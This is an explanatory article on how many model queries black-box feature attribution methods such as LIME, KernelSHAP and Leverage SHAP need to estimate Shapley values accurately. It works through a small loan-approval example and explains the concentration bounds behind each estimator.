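# Convergence guarantees for black-box feature attribution: how many queries an explanation needs, and what its accuracy shows about the model

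## What does a black-box attribution method estimate?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. A doctor might read these scores next to a list of symptoms, or a bank clerk next to the entries in a loan application. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) trace part of the demand for such explanations to regulation, citing the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the notices that American lenders owe to applicants they turn down.

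Two of the most widely used methods are LIME and KernelSHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP. Both methods treat the model as a black box, which means the explainer (the program that computes the scores) can only submit inputs and read outputs. A query is one evaluation of the model on one input, and m is the number of queries the explainer uses.

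Black-box access lets the same program explain a decision tree, a neural network or a future type of model, but the explanations can take a lot of computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier at the time. The number of queries needed therefore matters, and it depends on what the scores are supposed to approach.

### A loan model with three features

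Suppose a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, to decide on loans. The classifier takes an applicant's income, savings and postcode and returns the probability that the application belongs in the class "approve". For one applicant, it returns 0.9. The explainer submits altered copies of the application to find out which entries account for that probability.

A mask is a choice of which features keep their original value. The explainer replaces the others with values from a baseline, in this case the file of a single reference applicant. For any set S of features, the value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep their original values. Three features allow eight masks:

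| Features that keep the applicant's values | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| income | 0.5 |
| savings | 0.3 |
| postcode | 0.2 |
| income, savings | 0.9 |
| income, postcode | 0.5 |
| savings, postcode | 0.3 |
| all | 0.9 |

The reference applicant has a 0.2 chance of approval, which leaves a difference of 0.7 to explain. Switching the postcode never changes the output. Income alone adds 0.3 and savings alone add 0.1, but the two together add 0.7. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and any attribution method needs a rule for dividing it between them.

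With a single reference applicant, computing each value of v takes one query. Many implementations instead draw replacements for missing features from a distribution of baseline values, so v(S) is an average that takes many queries to estimate. Most of the theory counts evaluations of v, and this count equals the number of queries only when there is a single reference applicant.

### The Shapley value

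KernelSHAP uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up, and which wants to pay each of them for their contribution. In feature attribution, the features are the employees and v(S) is the profit.

Start from the baseline file and put the applicant's own values back one at a time. Each feature's marginal contribution is the change in v at the moment it enters. That change can depend on which features are already there, so the Shapley value of a feature is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of entry:

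| Order of entry | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, postcode | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| income, postcode, savings | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| postcode, income, savings | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| savings, income, postcode | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| savings, postcode, income | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| postcode, savings, income | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.25** | **0** |

The three scores sum to 0.7, the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline. Income and savings each get their separate effect plus half of the 0.3 they produce together.

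For d features there are d! orders, but many of them lead to the same comparison, and grouping them gives the usual formula for the score of feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, these fractions are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for savings alone, 1/6 for postcode alone and 1/3 for both, and the formula again gives 0.45.

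Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes v, like the postcode here, gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A bank that adds up the outputs of two models can add up the explanations as well.

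All four axioms are statements about v. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that every way of removing features produces scores that satisfy the axioms for its own value function, so the bank cannot use the axioms to choose a reference applicant.

Exact computation needs all 2^d values of v, because each has a nonzero weight in the formula. If the value for the mask that keeps savings and postcode were 0.6 instead of 0.3, income's score would fall from 0.45 to 0.35, and an explainer that skipped that mask could not detect the change from the other seven values. With 20 features there are more than one million values, and with 100 there are about 10^30. Shortcuts exist for linear models and decision trees, but they require looking inside the model, so an explainer with only black-box access has to approximate.

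### How LIME and KernelSHAP spend their queries

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on masked inputs. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the version for images. LIME first divides the image into d patches of similar colour, which serve as the features. It then makes altered copies, 1,000 by default, in which each patch independently has a 50% chance of being replaced by its mean colour. LIME queries the classifier on each copy and gives more weight to copies that kept more patches. The weights reflect Ribeiro and colleagues' definition of a faithful explanation as one that matches the model's outputs on inputs close to the one being explained. Finally, LIME fits a weighted linear regression, with a small penalty on large coefficients, to predict the outputs from a list of ones and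 zeros that records which patches each copy kept. The coefficient of a patch is its score.

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model with different weights. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values. A mask that keeps s of the d features gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. The empty and full masks get infinite weight, which forces the fitted model to reproduce v(none) and v(all) exactly. In the loan example, which has three features, the other six masks all get the weight 1/3, and the regression can be solved by hand. Because the scores must sum to 0.7, fitting the six masks amounts to fitting each feature's score to two numbers. For income, these are 0.3, the gain when income joins the baseline file, and 0.6, the loss when income leaves the applicant's file. Least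 squares gives the midpoint, 0.45. For savings, the numbers are 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is 0.25. The postcode's score is 0. The equivalence between the regression coefficients and Shapley values holds for any number of features, and Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace it back to work from 1988. When d is too large for a full regression, KernelSHAP samples masks with probabilities proportional to their weights and solves the smaller problem.

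### Target and estimator

A method's target, or estimand, is the exact quantity that its scores approach as queries increase. Its estimator is the procedure that turns a finite number of queries into scores. The sampling error is the difference between estimate and target that comes from using only some of the masks.

KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values of v. LIME also has a fixed target. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that its coefficients settle around a fixed vector and derived a formula for that vector, which depends on the model, the input and the method's settings. Their default weights, applied to all eight masks of the loan example without the penalty, give scores of about 0.53 for income, 0.33 for savings and 0.002 for the postcode. These sum to 0.86 rather than 0.7, and the postcode gets a small positive score although it never changes the output.

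The two sets of scores differ because the methods measure different quantities. Neither set contains sampling error, so more queries would not bring them closer. Lundberg and Lee count this against LIME, whose weights they call heuristic. One could equally say that LIME measures something else, the best linear fit near the input, and that a user should decide which quantity they want before worrying about precision.

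### What it means to converge

An estimator is consistent if its error tends to zero as the number of queries grows. (Lundberg and Lee also use the word "consistency" for an unrelated axiom about how scores respond when the model changes.) Consistency is a weak property. A consistent estimator cannot converge to the wrong value, but its error can still be large after a million queries.

A rate of convergence describes how fast the error shrinks as the number of queries, m, grows. For averages of independent random draws, the typical error is proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many queries. The rate doesn't give the size of the error at any particular m, so a user who can make 2,000 queries can't tell from the rate alone how accurate the estimate will be.

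A finite-sample guarantee states that, after a given number of queries, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The tolerance ε is the largest error the user will accept, in the same units as the model's output, and δ is the largest probability of exceeding ε that the user will accept. The probability is only over the explainer's random choice of masks, with the model and the applicant held fixed. If δ = 0.05, at most about one run in twenty will miss the target by more than ε.

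Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem have only approximate coverage at a finite number of draws. The theorem describes the distribution of an average as the number of draws goes to infinity. At any finite number, the true distribution differs from the normal curve by an amount that nobody can compute without knowing more about the game. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) made this point against an earlier analysis of random-order sampling. Such intervals may still work well in practice.

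Maleki and colleagues used an inequality that needs only the range of a feature's marginal contributions. In the loan example, income contributes either 0.3 or 0.6, a range of 0.3, and their formula gives 67 random orders for an error of at most 0.05 with probability 95%. If we know only that the output is a probability, contributions could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the same formula gives 2,952 orders. Eight queries would give the exact answer in this example. Such bounds are useful when 2^d queries are too many to run, but even then they can overstate the number of orders needed, since they must hold for the worst case that the known range allows.

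The same goes for query complexity, the number of queries sufficient or necessary to reach error ε with failure probability δ. Li, Yu and Low (2026) define it in *Adalina* as the minimum number that works for every value function within a fixed bound. They note that this number often depends on extreme cases in which v jumps between its highest and lowest possible values. A smooth model may therefore need far fewer queries.

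People relied on KernelSHAP scores for eight years before a theorem connected the number of queries to the size of the error. Three years after the method appeared, Covert and Lee showed in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that it is consistent. They could not prove that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average at a finite number of samples, but they found almost no bias in experiments. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gave the first finite-sample guarantee.

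### Error in one score, in the worst score and in the whole vector

"Error at most ε" can refer to the error in one score, the largest error in any score, or the Euclidean error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the explainer draws only one order for the loan applicant, and income comes first, the estimates are 0.3 for income, 0.4 for savings and 0 for the postcode. The error in the postcode's score is then zero, the largest error is 0.15, and the Euclidean error is about 0.21. The estimates still sum to the correct total of 0.7, so a correct total does not show that the scores have converged. They also rank savings above income, although income's true score is higher.

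A guarantee for one score is the easiest to get and to misread. If each of 100 scores has a 5% chance of missing its target by more than ε, an explanation may contain five such misses on average. The standard way to cover the worst score is the union bound, which allows each of the d features a failure probability of δ/d so that the chance of any miss is at most δ. This adds few queries, because in bounds like the one from Maleki and colleagues the number of queries depends on δ only through a logarithm.

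Bounding the Euclidean error is more demanding than bounding the worst error in any single score. If 100 scores are each off by 0.01, the worst error is 0.01 and the Euclidean error is 0.1. With d scores, the Euclidean error can be up to √d times the worst one. Since the number of queries grows with 1/ε², asking for the same ε in the Euclidean norm can multiply the number of queries by d. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019), which uses Shapley values to price training data, reports that gap for sampling random orders. The method needs on the order of d log d evaluations of v to bound the worst error and d² log d to bound the Euclidean error. Li and colleagues and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues both state their guarantees in the Euclidean norm. Two query counts are comparable only if they are for the same kind of error.

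All of these errors are absolute, so an error of 0.05 is small relative to a score of 0.45 but larger than a score of 0.02. Musco and Witter explain that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed factor, such as a fixed percentage of each value, is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

### Three ways an explanation can go wrong

The first source of error is using too few masks. This produces sampling error, which more queries reduce. An example is the single order that put savings ahead of income.

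An explanation can also use poor replacements for the missing features. A masked copy that combines one person's income with another person's savings may describe somebody who could not exist, and the model's output on it may not be meaningful. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that replacing features with a single fixed value can produce unrealistic inputs and misleading scores. Chen, Covert and colleagues give an example that involves no sampling. A linear model uses height, weight and gender, and the baseline is zero for every feature. If the data encode male as 0, a man's gender gets a score of 0. If they encode male as 1, an equivalent model gives his gender a score of −10. In the loan example, if the reference applicant lived in the same postcode as the applicant, the postcode would score zero however heavily the model relied on it. Using a distribution of baseline values,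 marginal or conditional, reduces this problem but introduces others.

The third failure is a target that does not answer the user's question. Suppose the applicant is thinking of spending the savings and wants to know how that would affect the application. If the savings would fall to the reference applicant's level, the answer is v(all) − v(income, postcode) = 0.4, which takes two queries to compute. The exact Shapley value of savings is 0.25, which is the wrong number for this purpose because it averages the 0.4 loss with the much smaller effect that savings have when income is at its baseline value. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues for this reason that papers should state which question their method answers. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they cite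 a proof that no method can satisfy even a short list of reasonable requirements at once.

A query bound usually covers only the sampling error. Musco and Witter say that their analysis begins once the value function v is fixed and does not depend on how the baseline was chosen, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues write that their methods work for any value function. The same theorem can therefore apply to loan files, images and text. But a bank can get the same kind of guarantee even if its reference applicant is poorly chosen.

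## How many queries does an average over random masks need?

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature enters, taken over all the orders in which features can enter. The simplest way to estimate it is to draw some orders at random and average the change over those. Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed this method, permutation sampling, in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), and Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010).

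In the loan example, income contributes 0.3 in half the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so a single draw has mean 0.45 and standard deviation 0.15. The average of k independent draws has a standard error of 0.15/√k, which is 0.015 after 100 orders and 0.0075 after 400. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders because the variance of the average falls as 1/k and the standard error is its square root.

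### A guarantee for one feature

The standard error describes a typical miss, while a guarantee has to limit the probability of a large one. Let X₁, …, X_k be a feature's contributions in k random orders, φ their mean, and r the distance between the smallest and largest possible contribution. For any λ > 0, the average exceeds φ by at least ε exactly when exp(λ Σ(Xⱼ − φ)) is at least exp(λkε). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level to its mean divided by that level. The orders are independent, so the mean here is a product of k factors, and Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(λ²r²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(kλ²r²/8 − λkε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε/r². The same argument covers underestimates, and adding the two cases gives Hoeffding's inequality:

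P(|estimate − φ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²/r²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for k gives the number of orders:

k = r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This formula gave the 67 orders for income in the previous section. For the same tolerance of 0.05 at 95% confidence, the normal approximation would give 35. The gap is small because income's contributions take the lowest and highest values in their range with equal probability, which gives the largest variance the range allows.

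Maleki and colleagues also give a bound for a user who knows the variance σ² of the contributions but not their range. It follows from Chebyshev's inequality and requires σ²/(δε²) orders, or 180 for income. This count grows in proportion to 1/δ, while the count from Hoeffding's inequality grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, so the gap between them widens as δ shrinks. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, the Chebyshev bound requires 90,000 orders and the Hoeffding bound requires 179.

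Štrumbelj and Kononenko worked out the worst case for a classifier that returns probabilities, where a contribution lies between −1 and 1 and its variance is at most 1. Getting the error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. They used the normal approximation for this figure; Hoeffding's inequality gives about 106,000. In practice they found much lower variances. Across 23 data sets and eight types of classifier, the largest for any feature was 0.44, and about 1,000 samples per feature gave reasonably small errors. But the total computation still rises with the number of features. On a data set with 279 features, explaining one prediction of a boosted model took more than an hour on an ordinary laptop of the time.

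### From one score to all of them

Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled each feature separately, using two queries per sample. Maleki and colleagues point out that one order can be used for all features without weakening the bound for any of them. Once the explainer has queried v(none) and v(all), each order takes d − 1 new queries and gives one contribution for every feature.

The errors of different scores then depend on each other, but the union bound does not require independence. With δ/d in place of δ, the formula becomes

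k = r² ln(2d/δ) / (2ε²)

The log d factor comes from this step, because ln(2d/δ) = ln(2/δ) + ln d. With income's range and tolerance, covering 100 features instead of one raises the number of orders only from 67 to 150. The total number of queries grows faster, as d log d, because each order takes d − 1 queries.

For the Euclidean error, the usual argument requires every score to be within ε/√d of its target. This multiplies the count by d and gives the d² log d that Jia and colleagues report.

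Permutation sampling uses more queries than necessary because each value v(S) enters the contributions of only two features, the one that has just joined S and the one that joins next. With 100 features, the query does not help estimate the other 98 scores.

### Using each query for every feature

Queries are easiest to reuse for the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value. A feature's Banzhaf value is its marginal contribution averaged equally over all 2^(d−1) sets of other features. In the loan example, it equals the Shapley value because only two features interact. In general, though, Banzhaf values need not sum to the total. If v were 1 for the full mask and 0 for every other mask, each of the three features would have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

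The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semi-values, which are averages of a feature's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on how many other features are present. One can generate any semi-value by drawing a number t between 0 and 1 from a fixed distribution and keeping each of the other features with probability t. Fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and drawing t uniformly gives the Shapley value.

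In *Data Banzhaf* (2022), which uses these scores to value training data, Wang and Jia introduced an estimator with maximum sample reuse. The explainer draws masks by flipping a fair coin for each feature. A feature's score is the average of v over the masks that keep it, minus the average over the masks that drop it. Each mask either keeps or drops each feature, so every query updates all d scores. Wang and Jia proved that reaching a given Euclidean error takes on the order of d log d queries, compared with d² log d when each feature has its own sample.

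The estimator has high variance, which its convergence rate does not show. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) attributes this variance to the size of v(S), which is usually much larger than the differences between neighbouring masks. Suppose the explainer of the loan model draws two masks, one that keeps income and savings (v = 0.9) and one that keeps only the postcode (v = 0.2). The estimated score of the postcode is then 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Permutation sampling would give the postcode a score of zero after a single order, because it compares masks that differ in one feature.

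Wang and Jia proved that no way of drawing masks makes a plain difference of two averages equal to the Shapley value. Masks drawn for another semi-value can in principle be reweighted to estimate it, but with 24 features and coin-flip masks, some terms need weights in the hundreds of thousands, so a few rare draws dominate the estimate.

Li and Yu (2024), in *One Sample Fits All*, avoided such weights by keeping separate averages for each mask size. Their one-for-all (OFA) estimator rests on an identity that *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) spells out for the Shapley value:

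φᵢ = (1/d) Σₛ [ average of v over masks of size s that keep i − average of v over masks of size s − 1 that drop i ]

The sum runs from s = 1 to d. For income in the loan example, the three differences are 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6, and their mean is 0.45. OFA uses 2d + 2 queries to compute the averages for sizes 0, 1, d − 1 and d exactly. It then samples masks of the remaining sizes, and each sampled mask updates one average for every feature. Li and Yu proved that on the order of d log d queries are enough to reach a given Euclidean error. The best earlier bound for the Shapley value was larger by a factor of log d. In Li and Yu's experiments, which included models trained on subsets of 24 data points, OFA converged to the Shapley value faster than the other estimators they tried.

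Unbiased KernelSHAP reuses queries in another way. The exact solution of the KernelSHAP regression combines a d × d matrix, which records how often each pair of features appears in a mask together, with a vector that depends on v. The original method estimates both from the sampled masks. Covert and Lee noticed in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the matrix depends only on the sampling distribution, so the explainer can compute it exactly and estimate only the vector. The result is a plain average over random masks that is correct on average at any number of queries, with variance that falls as 1/m. However, its variance was clearly higher than the original's in their experiments, and they recommended the original for practical use.

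Chen, Seshadri and colleagues later changed how often unbiased KernelSHAP draws each mask size and proved that on the order of d/(ε²δ) queries suffice. Li and colleagues showed in *Adalina* that this modified method is closely related to OFA. Both draw mask sizes with the same probabilities, and replacing the actual group sizes in OFA with their expected values gives the modified method. The bound for OFA contained log(d/δ), while the bound for the modified method had no log d but a much worse dependence on δ. This difference suggested that the log d factor came from the proofs rather than from OFA itself.

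### One inequality for the whole vector

The union bound is loose for the Euclidean error because it counts a run as a failure whenever any single score is off by more than ε/√d, even if the Euclidean error is well below ε.

Li and colleagues instead bound the length of the whole error vector, using a result from Yurinsky's 1995 book on sums of random vectors. Let X₁, …, X_m be independent random vectors with the same distribution and mean zero. Suppose their squared length is at most σ² on average and their length never exceeds B. Then, for every ε up to 3σ²/B,

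P(‖(X₁ + … + X_m)/m‖ ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−mε²/(4σ²))

The number of coordinates does not appear in the bound. The proof expands even powers of the length of the sum into products of inner products. Any product in which one of the vectors occurs exactly once averages to zero, since that vector is independent of the others and has mean zero. The remaining products can be bounded using only the lengths of the vectors. The rest of the argument is much like Hoeffding's, using Markov's inequality and a well-chosen λ.

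To use the inequality, Li and colleagues write the estimate as an average of vectors. The explainer draws a mask size s between 1 and d − 1 with probability q_s, then draws a random mask S of that size. For the Shapley value, it multiplies v(S) by 1/(q_s s) for each feature in S and by −1/(q_s(d − s)) for each feature outside S. It averages these vectors over m draws and adds (v(all) − v(none))/d to every score.

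The squared length of the vector of multipliers is

s/(q_s s)² + (d − s)/(q_s(d − s))² = d / (q_s² s(d − s))

Averaged over the random size, this becomes d × D(q), where D(q) is the sum over s of 1/(q_s s(d − s)). The explainer is free to choose the probabilities q_s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest possible D(q) is

D* = [ Σₛ 1/√(s(d − s)) ]², with s running from 1 to d − 1

The minimum requires q_s to be proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)), which favours very small and very large masks. OFA and the modified unbiased KernelSHAP already used these probabilities, and Li and colleagues proved that no other choice minimises their bound. For any semi-value, D* = [ Σₛ √(d(a_s²/s + a_{s+1}²/(d − s))) ]², where a_s is the total weight on marginal contributions to sets of s − 1 features. The Shapley value has a_s = 1/d for every s.

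With the best probabilities, the multipliers have squared length dD* for every mask. If C bounds the absolute value of v, then σ² is at most dD*C², and the inequality gives the number of queries:

m = (4 d D* C² / ε²) ln(2/δ)

For the Shapley value, the sum inside D* approaches π from below as d grows, so D* never exceeds π², or about 9.9. The number of queries is therefore proportional to d, with no factor of log d. The same inequality removes the logarithm from the number of queries for permutation sampling, but that number still grows as d² because each order requires d − 1 queries.

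The query bound for Unbiased KernelSHAP with its original probabilities, proportional to 1/(s(d − s)), still has a factor of log d under the new analysis. This matters little at ordinary numbers of features. D(q) is about 6.7 for 20 features, compared with an optimum of 6.2, and about 10.3 for 100 features, compared with 8.1. The better dependence on δ can matter far more. With 20 features, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, Chebyshev's inequality gives 247,000 queries for δ = 0.05, not much above the 182,000 from the vector inequality. For δ = 0.001, Chebyshev's inequality gives 12.4 million queries and the vector inequality gives 376,000.

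### Budgets for 20 and 100 features

For 20 features, the sum inside D* is 2.486, so D* is about 6.18. With a value function between −1 and 1, a Euclidean error of at most 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives 4 × 20 × 6.18 / 0.01 × ln 40, or about 182,000 queries. For 100 features, D* is about 8.1 and the count is 1.2 million. The table compares these counts with those from the earlier bounds under the same requirements.

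| Method and bound | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating every mask | 1,048,576 | about 10^30 |
| Permutation sampling, Hoeffding and union bound | 2.0 million | 66 million |
| OFA, Li and Yu's bound | 364,000 | 4.0 million |
| Mask average, vector inequality | 182,000 | 1.2 million |

The OFA row assumes that the explainer fixes in advance how many masks go into each average, because Li and Yu's theorem otherwise covers only smaller values of ε. With 20 features, the guarantee for permutation sampling is useless, since evaluating every mask would take half as many queries and leave no sampling error.

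Even 182,000 is far more queries than people usually make. LIME makes 5,000 altered copies by default for tabular data such as a loan file, and Li and colleagues used 1,000 queries per feature in most of their experiments, which would be 20,000 here. The formula guarantees an error of at most 0.30 with 20,000 queries and at most 0.60 with 5,000. An error of 0.60 is large for scores that sum to at most 2.

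Much of the gap comes from the inequality itself. Even for the worst value functions, which jump between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square Euclidean error after 182,000 queries is only about 0.026. If the errors of the 20 scores behaved like independent normal variables with equal variance, 95% of runs would stay within about 1.25 times that figure, and around 20,000 queries would then meet the original tolerance of 0.1. This assumption is plausible for large m but unproven.

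The bound C can also be larger than necessary. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a user might set C = 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every output lowers C to 0.5 without changing the Shapley values, because adding a constant to v changes no marginal contribution. For 20 features, the guarantee then requires about 46,000 queries, a quarter of the original number.

### Adapting to the value function

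Adalina extends this trick by learning the constant from the queries. Li and colleagues derived the exact mean squared error of the estimator. Its main term is dD*/m times the average of v(S)² over the sampled masks, so a model whose outputs all lie near 0.9 produces a noisy explanation even if the features barely matter. Subtracting a constant γ from v changes that average to the average of (v(S) − γ)², which is smallest when γ is the mean of v over the sampled masks, where it equals the variance of v.

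This mean is unknown in advance, but the explainer can estimate it without bias from the masks it draws for the scores. Adalina keeps running averages of v(S), the multipliers, and their product, and combines them at the end. It needs no extra queries, and its memory use grows only in proportion to d. Estimating γ from the same sample introduces a slight bias, and Li and colleagues proved that the resulting addition to the mean squared error shrinks as 1/m².

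The loan model is small enough to calculate the effect. Without centring, the mean squared Euclidean error of the mask average is 1.43/m. With γ at its best value of 0.45, it is 0.21/m, so the same accuracy takes about one-seventh of the queries. Permutation sampling has an even lower error, 0.09/m, although its worst-case bound is much weaker. It uses differences between neighbouring masks, which cancel everything the two masks have in common. This helps a lot when the model is smooth and has few interactions.

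Adalina's guarantee is looser than the one for the plain average. It requires (36 d D* C² / ε²) ln(4/δ) queries, or about 1.95 million for the 20-feature example, which is more than the number of masks. The proof bounds the error in γ and the error that would remain if γ were known, allows each bound half of the failure probability, and adds the two bounds. Li and colleagues note that biased estimators in general often perform better than their unbiased counterparts but have worse proven bounds. A user who chose by the guarantees would pick the plain average, even when Adalina's mean squared error is several times smaller.

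Li and colleagues tested Adalina on tree-based models for twelve data sets with 32 to 3,072 features, using exact scores computed from the tree structure for comparison. Adalina performed consistently well for the other semi-values, but for the Shapley value the modified unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate, probably because it subtracts a multiple of the mask size from v. For the Shapley value, subtracting any function of the mask size leaves the estimate correct on average. Outputs often rise or fall steadily as more features return to their original values, and subtracting a single constant can't remove this trend. In the loan example, subtracting (v(all) − v(none))/d for each kept feature reduces the mean squared error to 0.19/m, slightly below what the best constant achieves.

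## How many queries do KernelSHAP and other regression estimators need?

Subtracting a fixed amount for each kept feature makes a mask average less noisy without changing its target. Regression in effect subtracts a separate amount for each feature, and estimates these amounts from the queries already made. The sampling error of KernelSHAP therefore depends on how well a sum of feature scores fits v, rather than on how large v is.

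### The regression behind KernelSHAP

The Shapley values are the scores x₁, …, x_d that minimise

Σ w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(none) − (sum of xᵢ over the features in S) ]²

with weights w(s) = 1 / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)], on the condition that the scores sum to v(all) − v(none). The outer sum runs over every mask except the empty and full ones. These are the KernelSHAP weights given earlier without the constant factor d − 1, which does not affect the answer.

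In matrix form, the problem has one column for each feature and one row for each of the 2^d − 2 masks. KernelSHAP draws m rows at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It then divides each drawn row's weight by the probability of drawing it, so that the sampled sum of squares equals the full sum on average and all drawn rows count equally. Finally, it solves this smaller problem exactly.

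Suppose the loan model had no interaction, so income always added 0.3 and savings always added 0.1. The true scores would then fit every row perfectly, and regression would recover them exactly from any sample with enough different masks to determine them. Querying the empty mask, the full mask, income alone and savings alone would be enough. A mask average would still be noisy for this model.

In the actual loan model, the additive fit with Shapley scores of 0.45, 0.25 and 0 differs from v by 0.15 on four of the six masks. These residuals cause the sampling error, because their effects on the scores cancel over all masks but only roughly in a sample.

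KernelSHAP had no finite-sample guarantee for eight years, partly because of how earlier work, including Covert and Lee's, handled the condition on the sum. That work used a Lagrange multiplier, and Chen, Seshadri and colleagues explain that the resulting formula for the estimate is hard to analyse because it contains ratios of random quantities that depend on each other. Removing the condition made the proofs possible.

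### Which masks matter most

Musco and Witter removed the condition by writing each score as an equal share of the total, (v(all) − v(none))/d, plus a deviation zᵢ, where the deviations sum to zero. The matrix P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ subtracts a vector's mean from each entry, which makes the entries sum to zero. Let A be the weighted regression matrix multiplied by P, and let b hold the weighted outputs after subtracting v(none) and the equal shares. The task is then to minimise ‖Az − b‖² with no condition on z.

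The matrix A has a convenient property, AᵀA = P/d. To see why, look at the weighted regression matrix before the projection and multiply its transpose by the matrix itself. The entry for two different features i and j is the total weight of the masks that keep both, which is the same for every pair. The diagonal entry for i is larger by the total weight of the masks that keep i and drop j. There are C(d − 2, s − 1) such masks of size s, and

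C(d − 2, s − 1) × w(s) = 1/(d(d − 1))

for each of the d − 1 sizes, so the difference is 1/d. The product is therefore I/d plus a multiple of 11ᵀ, and the projection removes that multiple.

It follows that ‖Az‖² = ‖z‖²/d for any deviations z that sum to zero, so the full regression determines every combination of deviations equally well. A sample may not, because it can leave out rows that matter. The leverage score of a row is the largest share of ‖Az‖² that this row can account for, over all choices of z. For a mask of size s, the squared length of its row is w(s) × s(d − s)/d, and multiplying by d gives the leverage score:

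w(s) × s(d − s) = 1/C(d, s)

Since there are C(d, s) masks of size s, every size has a total leverage of 1. To sample in proportion to leverage, the explainer picks a size between 1 and d − 1 with equal probability and then a random mask of that size, without having to list the 2^d rows.

Musco and Witter built Leverage SHAP on this rule. The algorithm also queries masks in complementary pairs and never queries the same mask twice. It includes each pair independently with probability min(1, 2c/C(d, s)), choosing c so that the expected number of queries is m. As m grows, the algorithm first runs out of very small and very large masks to query, and at m = 2^d it returns the exact Shapley values.

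### From a good fit to accurate scores

Musco and Witter proved a guarantee for Leverage SHAP that requires a number of queries on the order of

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores then give a weighted sum of squared residuals over all masks that is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, so ε is a relative tolerance on the quality of the fit.

The d log(d/δ) term ensures that the sampled masks determine all the scores. With that many queries, the sampled rows reproduce ‖Az‖² to within 50% for every z at once, by a concentration inequality for random matrices. The d/(εδ) term controls the effect of the residuals. Over all masks, the weighted residuals are orthogonal to every column of A, as in any least-squares fit, but in a sample they are only roughly orthogonal, and the deviation shifts the scores. Musco and Witter bound the mean squared size of this deviation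 and apply Markov's inequality, so the term contains 1/δ rather than a logarithm.

Users care more about the scores than the fit, and the property AᵀA = P/d converts a guarantee on the fit into a bound on the error in the scores. Let R be the weighted sum of squared residuals for the true Shapley vector φ. For any other vector φ̃ with the correct total, the sum is R + ‖A(φ̃ − φ)‖² by orthogonality. The guarantee limits the second term to εR, and that term equals ‖φ̃ − φ‖²/d, so the squared Euclidean error is at most εdR.

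Musco and Witter express this bound relative to the size of the scores. They define γ = R/‖Aφ‖², and because ‖Aφ‖² is at most ‖φ‖²/d, they obtain

‖φ̃ − φ‖² ≤ ε γ ‖φ‖²

The ratio γ measures how far v is from additive. It divides the part of v that a sum of feature scores leaves unexplained by the part that differences between the scores explain. An additive v has γ = 0, and the loan model has γ = 0.015/0.034, or about 0.44. The denominator shrinks when all features have similar scores, so even a nearly additive model can have a large γ. In that case, the bound εdR is more informative. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the errors of all the regression-based methods rose with γ.

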